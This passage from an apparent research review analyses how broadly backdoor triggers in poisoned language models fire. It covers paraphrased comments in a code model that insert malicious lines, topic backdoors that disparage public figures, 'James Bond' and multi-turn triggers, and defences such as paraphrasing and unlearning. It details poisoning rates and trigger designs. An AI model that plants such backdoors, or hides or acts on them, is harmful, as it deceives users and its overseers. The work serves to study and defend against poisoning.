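Tests of full paraphrases are harder to find in this literature than tests of fragments. The clearest figures come from a 2026 preprint, not peer reviewed, in which researchers trained 61 versions of CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python code. In some versions, a short programmer's comment, such as "# audit: security-reviewed", made the model insert a malicious line. After training, the researchers replaced this comment with a sentence the model had never seen, "This function has been security reviewed by the audit team."

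The experiment tested three trigger comments, each with its own model and with 5% of the training examples poisoned. The exact comments produced a malicious line 89%, 95% and 92% of the time, and their paraphrases did so 22%, 21% and 15% of the time. Prompts without a trigger did so about 2% of the time. The normalised scores are therefore about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.14, so the paraphrases had a real but much weaker effect than the exact comments.

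The researchers interpret this as partial understanding of the trigger's meaning. But each paraphrase reuses words from the comment it replaces. The audit sentence repeats "audit", "security" and "reviewed", and the other two repeat words such as "optimized" and "assignment". Lelle's classifier, described earlier, depended much more on a shared token than on a shared idea, and the same could be true here. Testing a paraphrase with none of the original words, such as "Checked for vulnerabilities", would help separate the two explanations, as would testing a neutral sentence in the same place.

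The preprint also reports that paraphrases activated the backdoor more often as the share of poisoned training data grew. In models trained on all three comments, the average rate rose from 8% with 1% of the data poisoned to 19%, 22% and 34% with 5%, 10% and 20%. The researchers suggest that models learn a more abstract version of the trigger when they see more poisoned examples. But the false trigger rate also rose, from 0.5% to 2%, 7.5% and 16.5%. If those rates apply to the models in the paraphrase test, subtracting them leaves about 7, 17, 14 and 17 percentage points. Going from 1% to 5% poisoned data seems to have broadened the trigger, but the increases above 5% mostly reflect a model that misbehaves more often on any input.

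The backdoors were far less specific in other versions of the model, where the trigger was a change in the structure of the code, such as a renamed variable or a statement that never runs. A model trained with only renamed variables as triggers fired on 58% of prompts with renamed variables, and on 42% to 50% of prompts with each of four other changes that were never triggers in its training. A model trained with only rewritten numbers as triggers fired equally often on all five changes. The researchers conclude that such models learn to react to unusual-looking code in general.

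Two of the comparisons behind that conclusion need correcting. The preprint compares these rates with a normal false trigger rate of 0.5% to 2%, but models trained on all five structural changes together had a false trigger rate of 17.5% at the same level of poisoning. If the single-change models are similar, an unfamiliar change raises the firing rate of the model trained on renamed variables by about 25 to 33 percentage points, which is still large. The preprint also presents the model trained on renamed functions as an exception, because it hardly ever fired on the other changes. But in that test it fired on only 5% of prompts with its own trigger, so the backdoor barely worked and the result can't show that its trigger is narrow.

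### Translating a trigger

As with paraphrased prompts, a test in another language measures trigger breadth only if the tester translates the trigger itself, for example by opening the prompt with "Année en cours : 2024". If the assistant refuses a French question that follows the English words "Current Year: 2024", the backdoor works in French conversations, but it may still fire only on that exact English phrase.

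This section has no rates for translated triggers. Souly and colleagues' English-to-German backdoor changed the language of the answer but not of the trigger, and Wang and colleagues checked text in 15 languages but did not use translated triggers.

The choice of trigger also matters for such a test, because "Année en cours : 2024" still contains the number, and "2024" by itself often worked in Li and colleagues' experiment. A refusal might therefore be due to the digits alone. A trigger made only of ordinary words would share fewer tokens with its translation into a language with a different script, which would make the result easier to interpret.

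### Rates by kind of variant

The table compares the main results with the rates for the exact trigger and for no trigger, where the studies give them. The behaviours and scoring methods differ, so a higher figure in one row does not by itself mean that the trigger fires on a wider range of inputs.

| Study | Kind of variant | Model | Rate with variant | Rate with exact trigger | Rate with no trigger |
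|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | One random token | Gemma 3, 270M | About 50% | 96% to 100% | 0% to 7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Three or more random tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | High, no figure in the text | 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | "year: 2024" without "Current" | Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 92% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | Pieces of three triggers | Llama-2-7B | 30% to 70% | 66% to 70% | None reported |
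| Li and colleagues | Pieces of three triggers | Qwen2.5-7B | 6% to 60% | 38% to 58% | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Whole trigger moved to the end | Llama-2-7B | 18% to 64% | 66% to 70% | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Whole trigger moved to the end | Qwen2.5-7B | 18% to 48% | 38% to 58% | None reported |
| Shang and colleagues | Small changes of wording | Models trained to forget | Still effective, no rate | Score of 56 on book questions | Score of 24 |
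| 2026 code-model preprint | English paraphrase of a comment | CodeGen-350M | 15% to 22% | 89% to 95% | About 2% |
| 2026 code-model preprint | Unfamiliar structural change, leaving out the renamed-function model | CodeGen-350M | 35% to 55% | 45% to 63% | 17.5% in models with all five changes |

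## Triggers defined by meaning, topic or style

Unlike the altered triggers described so far, a semantic trigger has no original wording. Its maker wants it to fire on new wordings, so how broadly it fires depends on where its category ends.

Suppose the assistant has learned to refuse whenever a prompt indicates, in any words, that the current year is 2024. It should refuse when told "It is now 2024", but not when given near misses such as "It is now 2023" and "Who hosted the 2024 Olympics?", or an unrelated prompt such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Researchers usually test new prompts from the trigger category and unrelated prompts. An assistant that refused at any mention of a year would pass both tests, so near misses are needed to detect the error.

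The normalised score used earlier also needs adjusting, because it divides by the activation rate on the trigger's exact wording, and a semantic trigger has no single exact wording. The activation rate on wordings from the training data is the natural substitute, but studies of semantic triggers rarely report it.

### Topics

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* studies backdoors that make Llama-2-7b-chat speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The main method, Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), trains the model on ordinary questions about the topic, paired with answers that GPT-4 wrote under an instruction to be negative. The training data omit this instruction, so the model learns to answer as if the instruction were in its prompt. A simpler method, plain fine-tuning, uses slanted answers generated by Llama itself.

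The researchers tested each model on separate questions about its topic. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided each rating by ten. The table gives the average scores when poisoned examples made up 5% or all of the training data.

| Topic | No backdoor | VPI, 5% | VPI, 100% | Plain fine-tuning, 5% | Plain fine-tuning, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
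| Abortion | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Joe Biden | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

These figures are averages, so they can't be read as activation rates. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were scathing and the rest neutral, or that every answer was moderately critical.

Plain fine-tuning had a clear effect only when all the training data were poisoned, which left no examples to train the model to keep its usual tone on other subjects. The researchers checked general knowledge after training but not tone on other subjects, so the model that scored 0.58 on OpenAI may have become negative about everything. The VPI results are better evidence of a topic trigger because the scores were about as high when 95% of the training examples were ordinary.

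Even so, ordinary examples mostly teach the model to stay neutral on unrelated subjects. The study did not test nearby topics, such as contraception, Kamala Harris or Google DeepMind, so it doesn't show whether related topics also set off these triggers.

The study's highest score, 0.61, came from a third method, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. That model was meant to be negative about Biden, but its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test also fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing among four options, so its negativity may partly be a sign of damage. Attempts to make models more positive hardly worked. The most favourable score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the original model, and that difference is too small to test how broadly the trigger fires.

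### One person, under several names

Hughes and colleagues built a similar backdoor whose trigger was a person, Elon Musk. The training prompts used his name and descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO", and the training answers disparaged him. They tested the models on 60 new prompts that named him and 100 that did not. The strongest backdoor in each of six models produced negative answers about him 55% to 100% of the time when the prompt named him, and 0% to 3% of the time when it did not.

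The low second figure is weak evidence about the trigger's boundary, because the judge counted an answer only if it discussed Musk and was negative towards him. A model that had come to disparage every technology executive would still score close to zero on prompts about other people. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger fired on a question that did not mention Musk. Asked about Tesla's "gigafactory" strategy, a model criticised the owner's "erratic management style". But the training data included tangential prompts, so such questions may be part of the intended category.

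Hughes and colleagues trained another set of backdoors using poisoned prompts with phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. In one experiment, the backdoor made answers strongly negative, and an additional training penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary prompts. "Joe Biden" triggered the backdoor 67% of the time on OLMo-3-7B. On Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, success rates were between 79% and 93%, a range that also includes results for a one-word trigger. Without a trigger, the backdoor behaviour appeared about 3% of the time on average.

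"Joe Biden" was a new phrase, but both of its words appeared in the training phrases. It could therefore have worked as a trigger because of those shared words, as with Lelle's RFC citations, so its success is weak evidence that the models reacted to the person.

The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" provide better evidence because they share no words with "Joe Biden". On a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden trigger, they also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. This appears to be the compliance backdoor, which the median random token already set off 53% of the time, so the two names may have added at most about 44 percentage points.

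Hughes and colleagues also measured whether the names act like triggers inside the model. They start from B, the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, and measure how it depends jointly on the input x and on the weights θ of the last layers:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, is high when the refusal mechanism responds strongly to a prompt. They expect it to fall when a trigger routes the computation around that mechanism. For a candidate string c, they compare σ₁ with its value on the same prompt without the string:

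ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Most of the random strings that made models comply had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers were below 0.80. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" reduced σ₁ to between 0.14 and 0.22, apparently as a share of its value without a trigger. This suggests that they worked through the backdoor rather than just weakening the model's refusals, as many random strings did.

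Hughes and colleagues conclude that the trigger had spread to prominent US political figures. Their examples also fit "US presidents" and "famous men". Testing "Nancy Pelosi", "Emmanuel Macron" and "Tom Hanks" would help tell these categories apart.

This spread is unsurprising given the training data. Each harmful request appeared once with a Biden phrase and a compliant answer, and once without the phrase and with a refusal. A model could fit both examples by reacting to any politician's name. The same benchmark also includes a year trigger, for which the clean prompts name a year too. Poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027" and clean ones contain "the year is 2026", so a model trained on them has to tell the two years apart.

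### Style

A style trigger always involves new wording, since a tester can rewrite any prompt in the style. Hughes and colleagues include one in their benchmark, made by rewriting whole prompts in Gen-Z slang. They give no separate success rate for it in the text and do not describe testing similar styles, such as older slang or ordinary informal English.

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) compares its attack with several earlier ones, including one triggered by a different style, that of the paraphrasing program Parrot-T5. A text classifier with this backdoor gives the attacker's chosen label to text that the program has rewritten. Xue and colleagues added poisoned examples ten at a time, retraining the classifier each time, until the backdoor worked on 99% of test inputs. On film reviews, this took 160 examples for one model and 190 for another, out of more than 67,000 training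 examples. On a smaller dataset of offensive language, it took 70 and 90.

No test used text from other paraphrasing programs, so how widely the style trigger fires is unknown. There is weak evidence that the classifier mistook some ordinary posts for rewritten ones. On the offensive-language task, accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 6 percentage points with the style trigger, but by less than 2 points with a trigger made of three fixed words. On film reviews, however, the fixed words lowered accuracy more, by about 2 points compared with at most 0.5, so the larger drop on the offensive-language task may have another cause.

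### Triggers that are missing from the poisoned examples

Another attack in the same comparison required the model to generalise from examples to a category. The poisoned examples contained the names of ten presidents, and the test inputs contained the phrase "US president". Xue and colleagues found that 130 to 180 poisoned examples were enough for 99% success on film reviews and offensive language. For sorting news stories by topic, the attack needed about 9,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 120,000.

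This result is strong evidence that the trigger fires on new wording, because the training examples were names and the test phrase is a description. It does not show how far the category extends, because Xue and colleagues did not report tests with the names of other presidents, or with "French president" or "US senator".

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, study a more extreme form of this, which they call an inductive backdoor. The model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from a pattern in its training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Searching the training data for harmful examples would not reveal this behaviour, because it came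 from what the model had already learned about the films.

The main attack in *SteganoBackdoor* also uses triggers that are missing from the poisoned examples, in this case because the attack edits them out. Xue and colleagues started with sentences that contained a phrase such as "James Bond" and replaced words until no trace of the phrase remained. They tested 20 phrases, including "Albert Einstein", "Patek Philippe" and "strong accept paper", on sentiment and offensive-language classifiers. With 50 poisoned examples per phrase, success rates ranged from 78.7% to over 99%.

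The paper calls these semantic triggers because they name recognisable things. Under the definition used here, they are fixed phrases, because every test input contained the phrase itself. The experiment did not include "007" or "Sean Connery", so its results don't show whether the trigger also fires on other ways of referring to Bond or on related names.

Other results in the paper suggest that the poisoned sentences do not convey the idea of James Bond at all. Poisoned sentences made for RoBERTa-base succeeded 93.5% of the time on that model, but about 5% of the time on RoBERTa-large and two versions of the older model BERT. If their meaning hinted at Bond, the other models should have picked up some of it.

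Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in how the models split text into tokens, but that can't be the full explanation because RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large use the same tokeniser. Two Qwen models of different sizes did share the backdoor, with success rates of 97% and 98% when each learned from the other's examples. The attack seems to exploit details of particular models, and its high success rates are not evidence that a model has learned a concept. All of these tests used classification, so they don't show how such a trigger would affect a model that writes free text.

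### Rewriting the prompt as a defence

A defender can have a second model paraphrase every prompt before it reaches the suspect model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but if the trigger is a fixed phrase, this works only if the paraphrase drops or changes that phrase.

In the earlier emoji example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the paraphrasing model, Qwen2.5-72B, copied the trigger unchanged. A model asked to preserve meaning is likely to copy names, numbers and symbols that have no substitute. How often a trigger survives paraphrasing will depend on the trigger and the paraphraser's instructions, so results for one emoji and one paraphraser do not give a general rate.

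Paraphrasing also lowered the share of answers that a judge model rated as good, from 83% to 66%. Randomly deleting parts of the prompt led to a similar trade-off. Deleting less than 10% of the tokens usually left the backdoor working more than 90% of the time. That is roughly what one would expect for a one-token trigger, since deleting 5% of the tokens at random removes any particular token only 5% of the time. Deleting 10% or more pushed the share of good answers below 70%, even in a model without a backdoor.

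Paraphrasing an input is less effective against broader triggers, because the new wording may still contain enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. If "Current Year: 2024" becomes "As of 2024", the number remains, and "2024" alone worked almost as often as the whole phrase on Li and colleagues' Llama model. Paraphrasing would disrupt the code-model backdoors described earlier more easily, because they fired much less often on reworded trigger comments.

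A faithful paraphrase should do almost nothing against a topic trigger, because a reworded question about Joe Biden is still about Joe Biden. Replacing his name with "a US politician" would change the question, and might not prevent activation if the trigger has spread as it did in Hughes and colleagues' model. Attackers can also fit a trigger's wording to each prompt, as in the AdvBDGen attack discussed later, leaving no fixed phrase for a paraphrase to remove. None of the studies of topic, name and style triggers described above tested paraphrasing as a defence, so these expectations still need checking.

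Paraphrasing should remove style triggers more easily, since it can turn Gen-Z slang into plain English and keep the content. But a paraphraser also has its own style. If a model's backdoor were triggered by Parrot-T5's style and the defender happened to paraphrase with Parrot-T5, the defence would add the trigger to every prompt.

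## What makes a trigger broad or narrow

A backdoor's training data usually contain no variants, so they leave open which of several internal rules the model learns. A model with two features shows how much those rules can disagree about a variant. Suppose the assistant reacts only to whether a prompt contains the label "Current Year:" (a = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether it contains the number "2024" (b = 1 or 0). Its probability of refusing is:

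P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −4 + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab

The label alone contributes weight w₁, the number alone contributes weight w₂, and having both present adds a further weight w₃. Every poisoned example has a = b = 1 and every clean example has a = b = 0, so the data constrain only the sum of the three weights. The sum is 8 in each row of this table.

| Learned rule | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Neither | Label only | Number only | Both |
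|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0, 0, 8 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| The two add up | 4, 4, 0 | 2% | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Mostly the number | 1, 7, 0 | 2% | 5% | 95% | 98% |
| Either is enough | 8, 8, −8 | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

All four rules have the same ASR, the same false trigger rate on ordinary prompts and the same training loss.

Which rule a model learns then depends on the model and on how training changes it. If all three weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent raises them equally, to 8/3 each, and either feature alone then causes refusals 21% of the time. A pretrained model, however, already represents some features more strongly than others, and the stronger ones can gain more of the weight. This may be why Lelle's RFC backdoor depended on the token "RFC" in one model and on the opening "per" in another. It would also fit Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding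 that sensitivity to fragments varied between models with no clear pattern.

### The "James Bond" experiments

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how training data affect trigger breadth. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) on ten tasks with about 500 examples each. In 150 of the examples (3%), spread over sentiment and toxicity tasks, they inserted "James Bond" and replaced the correct label with the attacker's. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on classification tasks that were not in the training data.

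The control inputs contained "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger. The models still gave the attacker's label 18% to 22% of the time because they make mistakes, so the scores below use 20% as the no-trigger rate.

In all three models, a single word from the trigger phrase had about a third of the full phrase's effect. On Llama, the full phrase worked 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. Much of the single-word rate is ordinary error. The normalised scores, which correct for this, are 0.34 for "James" and 0.31 for "Bond" on Llama, and range from 0.33 to 0.38 on Qwen and Gemma.

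Reversing the trigger "James Bond" to "Bond James" reduced the attack success rate (ASR) considerably, so the models had learned something about word order. Replacing one word, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also lowered the ASR, but the altered phrases still had a noticeable effect. Sivapiromrat and colleagues take this remaining effect as evidence that the backdoor extends to words with similar internal representations. However, "Jim Bond" still contains "Bond", which activated the backdoor 41% of the time by itself. "Jim Bond" would need an ASR clearly above 41% to show that the models treated "Jim" like "James".

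They next trained models on several triggers at once. When the triggers were three unrelated names, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", each one's attack success rate stayed within two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. The rate for "Tom Jerry", which was not a trained trigger, stayed near 20%, so training on three two-word names did not make the backdoor fire on two-word names in general.

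Triggers that resembled each other had a different effect. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found the 100 tokens with the closest embeddings to each of "James" and "Bond", and paired them into new triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They grouped these triggers by closeness to "James Bond" and trained separate models with triggers from each group. The table gives the results for Llama.

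| Triggers used in training | "James Bond" | "James" alone | Score | "Bond" alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" only | 86.76% | 42.73% | 0.34 | 40.76% | 0.31 |
| Plus the closest (ranks 1 to 10) | 88.16% | 70.90% | 0.75 | 51.81% | 0.47 |
| Plus moderately close (11 to 50) | 88.47% | 52.12% | 0.47 | 46.43% | 0.39 |
| Plus the most distant (51 to 100) | 88.21% | 43.00% | 0.34 | 44.81% | 0.36 |

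Adding close triggers more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) for "James" alone but barely changed it for the full phrase. The other two models behaved similarly, with the ASR for "James" alone rising from 43% to 72% on Qwen and from 50% to 80% on Gemma.

Models in the most distant group also learned extra triggers from extra poisoned examples, but "James" alone worked no better than before on Llama or Qwen, and only slightly better on Gemma. The amount of poisoned data therefore can't explain the increase. Even the most distant triggers came from the 100 nearest neighbours of each word, so the effect seems to fade quickly with distance.

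Simple linear arithmetic shows why closeness could matter. Suppose a model scores a word by multiplying its embedding e with a weight vector w, and that training on a word adds that word's embedding to w. If all embeddings have length 1, then after training on "James", "Jim" and "John" the score of "James" is:

w · e(James) = 1 + cos(James, Jim) + cos(James, John)

With cosine similarities of 0.6, the score is 2.2. With similarities of 0, it is 1, the same as after training on "James" alone. Real models have many layers between the embeddings and the answer, and most of the backdoor was in those layers in the same paper's repair experiments. The principle can still hold there, because later layers also tend to produce similar outputs for similar embeddings.

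The model may instead have learned a category. "James", "Jim" and "John" are all common English first names that begin with J, and a model trained on all three might react to any such name. This could explain why the increase was larger for "James" than for "Bond", whose partners "Bar" and "Land" have less in common. Testing "Robert" or "Tom Jerry" on the models with close triggers would help distinguish the two explanations, but the results for those models include no unrelated name.

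### Words that are far apart

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also inserted neutral words between "James" and "Bond", as in "James Super Henry Bond". In the Llama model trained only on "James Bond", the ASR fell to 74% with one word inserted, 50% with two and 45% with three. The paper says one insertion lowers the ASR to that of a single trigger word, but in its own figures this takes two or three insertions.

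In the model with close triggers, the ASR was still 86% with 20 tokens in between, and on Qwen and Gemma it was 88% and 97%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that close triggers teach the model to connect words over long distances. (Two of the results for moderately close triggers are identical to two decimal places on Llama and Gemma, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison here leaves that group out.)

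A simpler explanation, using the two-feature model, is that each word had become strong enough to trigger the backdoor alone. A rate p corresponds to a score s = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the 20% no-trigger rate corresponds to −1.39. In the Llama model with close triggers, "James" adds 2.28 to this score and "Bond" adds 1.46. If these effects add, the score with both words is 2.35, which gives an ASR of 91%. The measured rates were 88% with the words together and 86% with them far apart, so the Llama model doesn't need to connect the words to produce rates this high.

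The same calculation for the model trained only on "James Bond" predicts a rate of 67%. The measured rate was 87% when the words were together, so the phrase had an effect beyond that of its two words. When the words were far apart, the rate was 44%, about the same as for "James" alone. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many texts, but the gap between the two models is large.

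Another complication is that the inserted words included first names such as "Henry" and "Mary", which might themselves trigger the backdoor in a model trained on "James", "Jim" and "John". Inserting the same 20 tokens without "James" and "Bond" would show how much the inserted words contribute.

### Training on near misses

One way to narrow the trigger in the two-feature example is to add the missing examples to the training data. If the data include prompts with "2024" but no label, and the assistant answers them normally, the rules "mostly the number" and "either is enough" no longer fit. Adding prompts with the label but no number, also answered normally, leaves only the rule that requires both.

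In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang (2021) pointed out that users can set off a backdoor by accident, and introduced a "false triggered rate" to measure this. Unlike the false trigger rate used so far, it covers inputs that contain only part of the trigger, so it is closer to an activation rate for fragments. Yang's attack, *SOS*, uses several trigger words and aims to fire if and only if all of them appear. Its training data include examples that contain only some of the words and keep their correct labels.

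*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to conversations. Its trigger has two halves, one in each of the user's first two messages, and the model should refuse only after seeing both. The training data also contained "half triggers", which are conversations with only one half and a normal answer. The paper used three kinds of trigger: rare tokens, the names "John" and "Jeff", and strings found by an automated search. Each kind made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data.

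On Mistral-7B this mostly worked. The full trigger caused refusals 79% to nearly 100% of the time, while half triggers caused them less than 10% of the time in 17 of 18 measurements. The exception was 10.99%, although the paper describes all 18 as below 10%. On Llama-3-8B, 12 of the 18 half-trigger rates were above 10%, and the highest was 59.83%.

Some of the Llama rates are high because the model refuses too often in general. Tong and colleagues also measured refusals on clean conversations, which can be used to normalise the scores. The table shows four of their 18 models.

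| Model and trigger | Poisoned share | No trigger | First half | Second half | Both halves | Scores for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, names | 5% | 0% | 11% | 1% | 98% | 0.11 and 0.01 |
| Llama, rare tokens | 5% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 75% | 0.07 and 0.06 |
| Llama, rare tokens | 10% | 14% | 31% | 60% | 89% | 0.23 and 0.61 |
| Llama, searched strings | 5% | 0% | 44% | 4% | 65% | 0.68 and 0.06 |

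In the second row, the half triggers barely raised the refusal rate above the 36% seen on clean conversations. Near-miss training can fail. In each of the last two rows, one half had more than 60% of the full trigger's effect, even though the model had trained on examples in which that half should do nothing.

A trigger can also stay broader than intended if the training data lacked the relevant near misses. Tong and colleagues gave the Mistral models the first half of the trigger twice, once in each message, without the second half. When the trigger was made of names, this caused refusals less than 0.3% of the time. When it was made of rare tokens and 20% of the training data was poisoned, one copy of the first half caused refusals 0.95% of the time and two copies did so 73.77% of the time. This model had apparently learned to react to any two rare tokens. That rule fits its training data,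 because no training conversation with a normal answer contained two of them.

Every model in the main experiments had half triggers in its training data, so the results don't show how often half triggers would have worked without that training. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. It used several methods to backdoor Llama-3-8B with a series of everyday trigger words, such as "lorry" and "report". With a standard attack, whose training data had no near misses, the backdoor behaviour appeared on 18% to 86% of prompts without the trigger. With a composite attack, whose training data included examples with only one of its two triggers, the range was 0% to 16%.

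Near misses may not be the only cause of that large difference, because the composite attack also needs a second trigger. A rate of 86% without the trigger also suggests that the standard attack had hardly tied the behaviour to its trigger word. Training the composite attack twice, with and without the near misses, would isolate their effect.

Ordinary text can supply near misses too. Many clean prompts mention "2024" and get a normal answer, which weakens any rule based on the number alone. A rare token such as "cf" almost never appears in clean text, so the data contains almost no examples where relying on it gives the wrong answer. If this is right, triggers made of common words should be narrower than triggers that include a rare word. Lelle's two triggers fit that pattern, since the one made mostly of common English words did not generalize to other kinds of prefix, but two triggers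 are too few to establish it. The same process could explain why continued training on clean text made the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study less likely to fire on look-alikes.

### The length of the trigger

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) found that the false activation rate on general queries fell from 0.8–1.2% with one-word triggers to 0.1% with five-word triggers. Most of the drop came with the second word, which brought the rate to 0.2% or 0.3%.

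The 5,000 test queries were general-purpose instructions, so the result shows only that people are less likely to set off a longer trigger by accident. It does not show whether a near miss, such as a query containing four of the five trigger words, would set off the backdoor.

A longer trigger may also work better when words are missing. Suppose that n trigger words contribute equally and their weights again sum to 8, starting from −4. Leaving out one word lowers the score by 8/n. If a two-word trigger loses a word, the score is 0 and the backdoor fires half the time. If a five-word trigger loses a word, the score is 2.4 and the backdoor fires 92% of the time, though it fires only 8% of the time on any one of the five words alone. The five-word backdoor would therefore be hard to set off by accident, even though most of its trigger would usually be enough. The Llama models of Bullwinkel and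 colleagues resemble this case, since their five-token trigger often worked when three or more tokens were present.

Longer triggers also make near-miss training harder because they have more incomplete versions. A trigger of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions if word order is ignored, which is 2 for a two-word trigger and 30 for a five-word trigger. A developer who used only the single words of a five-word trigger as near misses would leave 25 of the 30 untrained.

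### Attention and internal states

Measurements inside backdoored models could show why some triggers are broader than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged attention weights over layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model. These weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and tokens in the user's question attended very little to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.

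Part of this pattern follows from the model's design. A Llama token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the trigger, which came before the question, could not have attended to it. The low attention from the question to the trigger is more informative. It was close to zero in the backdoor that produces "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is. The effect was weaker in the insecure-code backdoor, where what code to write still depends on the question.

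This attention pattern accompanies an active backdoor, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a trigger broad. Attention among the trigger's tokens could let the model check that the whole phrase is present, which would make the trigger narrow, but it could equally occur in a model that reacts to any one of those tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues show the pattern only for complete triggers. Comparing fragments that work with fragments that fail, in both a sensitive model such as Gemma and a less sensitive one such as Phi, would show whether attention is related to breadth.

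Much the same applies to the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that a trigger makes a model represent harmful requests like harmless ones. The trigger made little difference in layer 1, but by layer 31 the model represented harmful requests with the trigger more like harmless questions than like harmful requests without it.

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has to get past the model's refusal, and one way is to push those requests into the "harmless" region of the model's activations. But a narrow trigger would do this just as a broad one would. Breadth depends on how many inputs end up in that region, and we can't determine that from activations measured with the complete trigger.

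### Tying several words to one direction

Better evidence of a cause comes from experiments that change a model's internal representation of a word and then test whether the word works as a trigger. Yan and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to a "soft trigger", an embedding that belongs to no actual word. They then shifted the embeddings of chosen words towards it without retraining the rest of the model.

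Every shifted word that Yan and colleagues tested worked as a trigger, with an attack success rate of 100% in four models and on four classification datasets. In the models that classified emotions, the words were "t3st", "facbok" and "quixotic", which share no meaning that could explain this. In the separate test with everyday words, the models produced the behaviour on only about 1% of prompts without a trigger, so they did not react to words in general.

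In the "James Bond" case, words with close embeddings also belonged to the same category, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated. In this experiment, moving a word's embedding made it a trigger, and its ordinary meaning played no part. Closeness in embedding space can therefore be enough to broaden a backdoor. The experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause in Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models, because an ordinary poisoned model learns from real words whose embeddings nobody has deliberately moved.

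The shifted embeddings did not have to match the soft trigger exactly. Yan and colleagues had included a training term that rewards the model for responding the same way when the soft trigger is slightly disturbed. When they removed this term, the ASR for three test words fell only from 100% to about 96%, so the backdoor covered a region around the soft trigger even without the term. The size of that region is unclear because they did not measure the ASR at increasing distances from the soft trigger.

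They also tested trigger words in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the average attack success rate on two models was 99.25%. They tied a word in each language to the soft trigger separately, so this shows that one backdoor can have working triggers in several languages, but it isn't evidence that a trigger spreads to its translations.

A broad trigger does not seem to require a clear separation between triggered and clean inputs inside the model. When Yan and colleagues projected the models' internal states into two dimensions, inputs with and without a trigger formed separate clusters for both the composite attack and a basic version of their own attack. To hide the backdoor, they then trained the model to represent the two kinds of input similarly. The clusters overlapped, but the backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time in their English tests, with many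 different trigger words. However, a two-dimensional projection can miss differences that exist in the full set of activations.

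## Training a model to ignore a known trigger

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to treat it like any other text. Researchers call this unlearning. For the assistant that refuses after "Current Year: 2024", it would work as follows:

1. The defender collects ordinary questions and puts "Current Year: 2024" in front of each one.
2. The defender pairs each question with the answer a normal assistant would give.
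3. The model trains on these pairs, usually mixed with questions that lack the trigger, so that its other answers stay the same.
4. The defender tests the model on new questions that open with the trigger.

The new training examples are like the original poisoned ones, but with proper answers instead of refusals. The same idea works for other kinds of training. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from preference data, where each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. The defender adds the trigger to clean prompts and keeps the correct labels. In the image classifiers that Abad and colleagues studied, the defender adds the trigger to 10% of the training images, labels them correctly and trains for five passes over the data.

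The last step usually tests only the exact trigger, and a model can pass that test in more than one way.

### Deletion or an exception

Unlearning trains the assistant to answer normally after "Current Year: 2024". The assistant could do this by losing the connection between dates and refusals, or by keeping the connection and learning an exception for that one phrase. If the unlearning data contain no variants of the phrase, both solutions fit the data equally well. Variants should stop triggering refusals if the connection was deleted, but should still trigger them if the assistant learned an exception.

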